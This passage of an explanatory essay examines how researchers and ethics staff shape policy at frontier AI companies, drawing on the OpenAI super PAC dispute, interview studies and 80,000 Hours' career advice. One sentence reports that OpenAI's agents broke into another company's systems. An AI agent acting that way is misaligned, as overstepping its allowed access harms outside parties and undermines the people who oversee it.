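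The timing complicates that explanation. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans' second payment would arrive in the first three months of 2026, but it hadn't arrived by the end of March, some weeks before the meeting with Lehane. Either staff complaints had been having an effect for longer than the public record shows, or Brockman already had doubts. In a May interview he said he didn't agree with all the group's spending.

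By September, OpenAI had other reasons to want stricter rules, including the discovery that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Curi's sources close to the companies say executives also adapted to a public backlash. Some regulation had come to look inevitable, so they tried to make the rules as favourable as possible. Employees probably sped up the change and helped decide what it included, but they weren't the only cause.

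The statement also persuaded people inside OpenAI more than people outside it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely described the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, believed that Lehane could shut the group down in its current form. Page invited correction and nobody offered any, but that doesn't confirm his claim.

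### Why the researchers had leverage

Nearly all the employees who publicly took part in the dispute had technical jobs. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the June statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to congressional offices. Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave money to the Guardrails Alliance, told WIRED that four years of research on AI's harms would go to waste without rules that held companies accountable. The employee donors Pho and Waldron identified had also backed the side Brockman was spending money to oppose.

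Policy staff may have argued for the same changes in private. They had a practical reason to, since a lobbyist for OpenAI can't easily promote one policy while officials believe the company wants another. Roon, a well-known pseudonymous employee, wrote that the super PAC and the global affairs team held opposite views on certain issues. But public accounts mostly describe global affairs as the department that employees complained to.

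Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. Companies can't build better models without them, and in 2025 the most sought-after could get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An investor in OpenAI told her that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep such people. A threat to resign is more powerful when the employer has no good replacement. Some policy specialists are hard to replace too, but a company is unlikely to change its position on a bill to keep one policy manager.

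Even elite researchers face limits. On October 1, a day after news of Brockman's reversal broke, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. The firings may have had nothing to do with politics, but they could reasonably have made other employees more careful about what they shared.

The researchers' influence can make policy work harder. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that AI companies switched between opposing and supporting proposals. One source close to the administration thought OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company, although a White House official called it an incredible partner. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. Someone who negotiates for a frontier company may therefore have to satisfy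 colleagues who took no part in the negotiations.

### What gave ethics staff authority

Two interview studies of AI ethics staff give a less dramatic picture of ordinary work inside technology companies. These staff try to change products, for example by testing whether a system treats some groups unfairly, so they resemble product policy and frontier governance staff more than lobbyists.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on one researcher's interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. The team contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, so the most tightly restricted employees are probably missing. Four of those who agreed wouldn't let the interviewer record them.

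Product teams were mostly friendly, but ethics staff rarely had the authority to make them do anything. Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

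Frequent reorganisations made things worse by disrupting the personal relationships that staff without formal authority relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected that if a product went wrong, he would become the whistleblower and have no protection.

Interviewees thought they would have had more authority if leaders had required reviews early in development, paid for them, and let ethics staff insist on changes before a launch. One had heard that a company-wide ethics target was the best thing to get from a chief executive, because staff earned promotion by meeting targets. Without such support, they used persuasion; one avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product.

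Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States and found much the same lack of authority. Arguing that regulation required a change, or that it would improve quality, did help staff to change products. Staff also made their work last by building it into release procedures and reusable tools. But these methods did little for concerns that involved neither a legal duty nor a product defect, and Ahlawat and colleagues call the result a "minimum viable ethics".

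The two studies agree closely, although Ahlawat and colleagues had read the earlier one and used some of its ideas. Neither measured how often staff succeeded or sampled policy teams at frontier companies. Their most useful implication for such teams is that law can give staff more influence inside a company. A governance manager who wanted a risk report in 2022 had to persuade colleagues that it was worthwhile. In California she can now point out that the law requires her company to publish a safety framework and follow it, but she still has to persuade colleagues to run any test that the framework leaves out.

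### The surveys behind 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours bases its review of work at frontier companies partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts, but the surveys are less informative about policy jobs than they sound.

In the earliest survey, 80,000 Hours asked whether people who want to help prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities, or avoid them. It broadcast the 11 anonymous answers on its second podcast, 80k After Hours. "Capabilities" here means what models can do, so the question was mainly about research and engineering jobs that make models more powerful. A lobbyist or the manager of a safety framework affects capabilities only indirectly.

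The experts disagreed, and some didn't give a clear yes or no. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one expert began by saying that there is no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world. Another thought the considerations on both sides were about equally strong. One wished the companies would slow down somewhat but then qualified this, and another pointed out that some safety research is closely tied to capabilities. The expert who thought one more researcher would hardly speed up the field added that such a person might become better placed to influence a company's decisions.

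80,000 Hours ran two follow-up surveys before it revised the review in August 2024. The review doesn't state how many people answered them or how their answers split. The experts in the published survey are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many worked for the companies or had left them. That matters because the field is small, and many experts have been employees, grant recipients or close friends of both. The surveys are good evidence that informed people disagree, but not of which side has more support.

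### Pay, secrecy and the people around you

Several pressures can change what employees say or think without anyone giving an order.

Equity probably affects an employee's decision to stay more than it affects her opinion of any one rule. Suppose a policy manager receives $1 million in shares that become hers in equal parts over four years. If a strict audit law lowered the company's value by 1%, it would cost her $10,000. If she resigned after one year, she would give up $750,000. Many companies spread out share grants this way, and 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of it.

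Until May 2024, OpenAI added to that pressure with exit agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. People who left before then may have given fewer or less critical accounts than they otherwise would have.

Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, even after a person leaves. A former employee may be free to call a company reckless but not to describe the test result behind that opinion, so outsiders hear the opinion without the evidence. Companies do have good reasons to keep some things secret, especially security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities.

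Social pressure is harder to notice. 80,000 Hours thinks an employee is unlikely to reverse their views, but may come to take risks less seriously because friendly, intelligent colleagues do. Managers who praise the company's work will mostly mean it, but companies tend to hire and keep people who believe in that work. Colleagues can also change an employee's mind with good arguments, and the employee may find it difficult to tell whether they were persuaded or just got used to the view.

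Conflicts of interest can outlast the job. Brundage expected people to read his statements differently because of where he had worked, and he worried that accepting OpenAI's support after he left would compromise his independence or appear to. Someone who moves to a regulator can sell their shares, but they will still have friends at the company and remember defending its position.

### How well the suggested precautions hold up

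80,000 Hours advises people who join a frontier company to keep friends outside it, speak up selectively, watch for changes in their role and be ready to quit. This is sensible advice based on judgement and conversations, but nobody appears to have tested whether employees who follow it behave differently.

Friends outside the company can notice when someone's views drift, but they can't help much with a decision whose details are confidential. In AI safety, many of them also work for another frontier company or depend on its donors. A friend who knows little about AI but has no stake in the industry may sometimes be the better judge.

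80,000 Hours recommends spending almost all working time on doing the job well, because a company gives more weight to criticism from a high performer. This advice suits an engineer or a governance manager, but it is awkward for a lobbyist, whose managers may define good performance as winning support for the position he or she wants to criticise. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also found that objecting loudly was risky when the company had no formal process for raising objections.

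Watching for changes in the role is probably useful. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reduction jobs to try for other roles instead. Employers can also change the jobs of current staff, as happened with Brundage's team and the staff Google moved to global affairs. An employee who wrote down the job's purpose at the start could at least compare the job with it a year later.

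Being ready to quit does more to protect employees' consciences than to change companies. Resigning is a realistic choice only for people with savings and, ideally, an outside reputation. One departure can matter a great deal. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped expose the company's use of such agreements, which it then abandoned. But he had specific, embarrassing information that reporters could check. A policy manager who resigns over a change of emphasis in a position paper will probably just be replaced.

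Some protections are easier to get before accepting an offer, while the company is still trying to hire the candidate. Applicants can ask who reviews outside writing, what they would have to sign on leaving, when their shares vest, and whether they could decline to lobby for a position they think is harmful. Junior applicants may not be able to negotiate these terms, but they can still find out which freedoms the job doesn't include.
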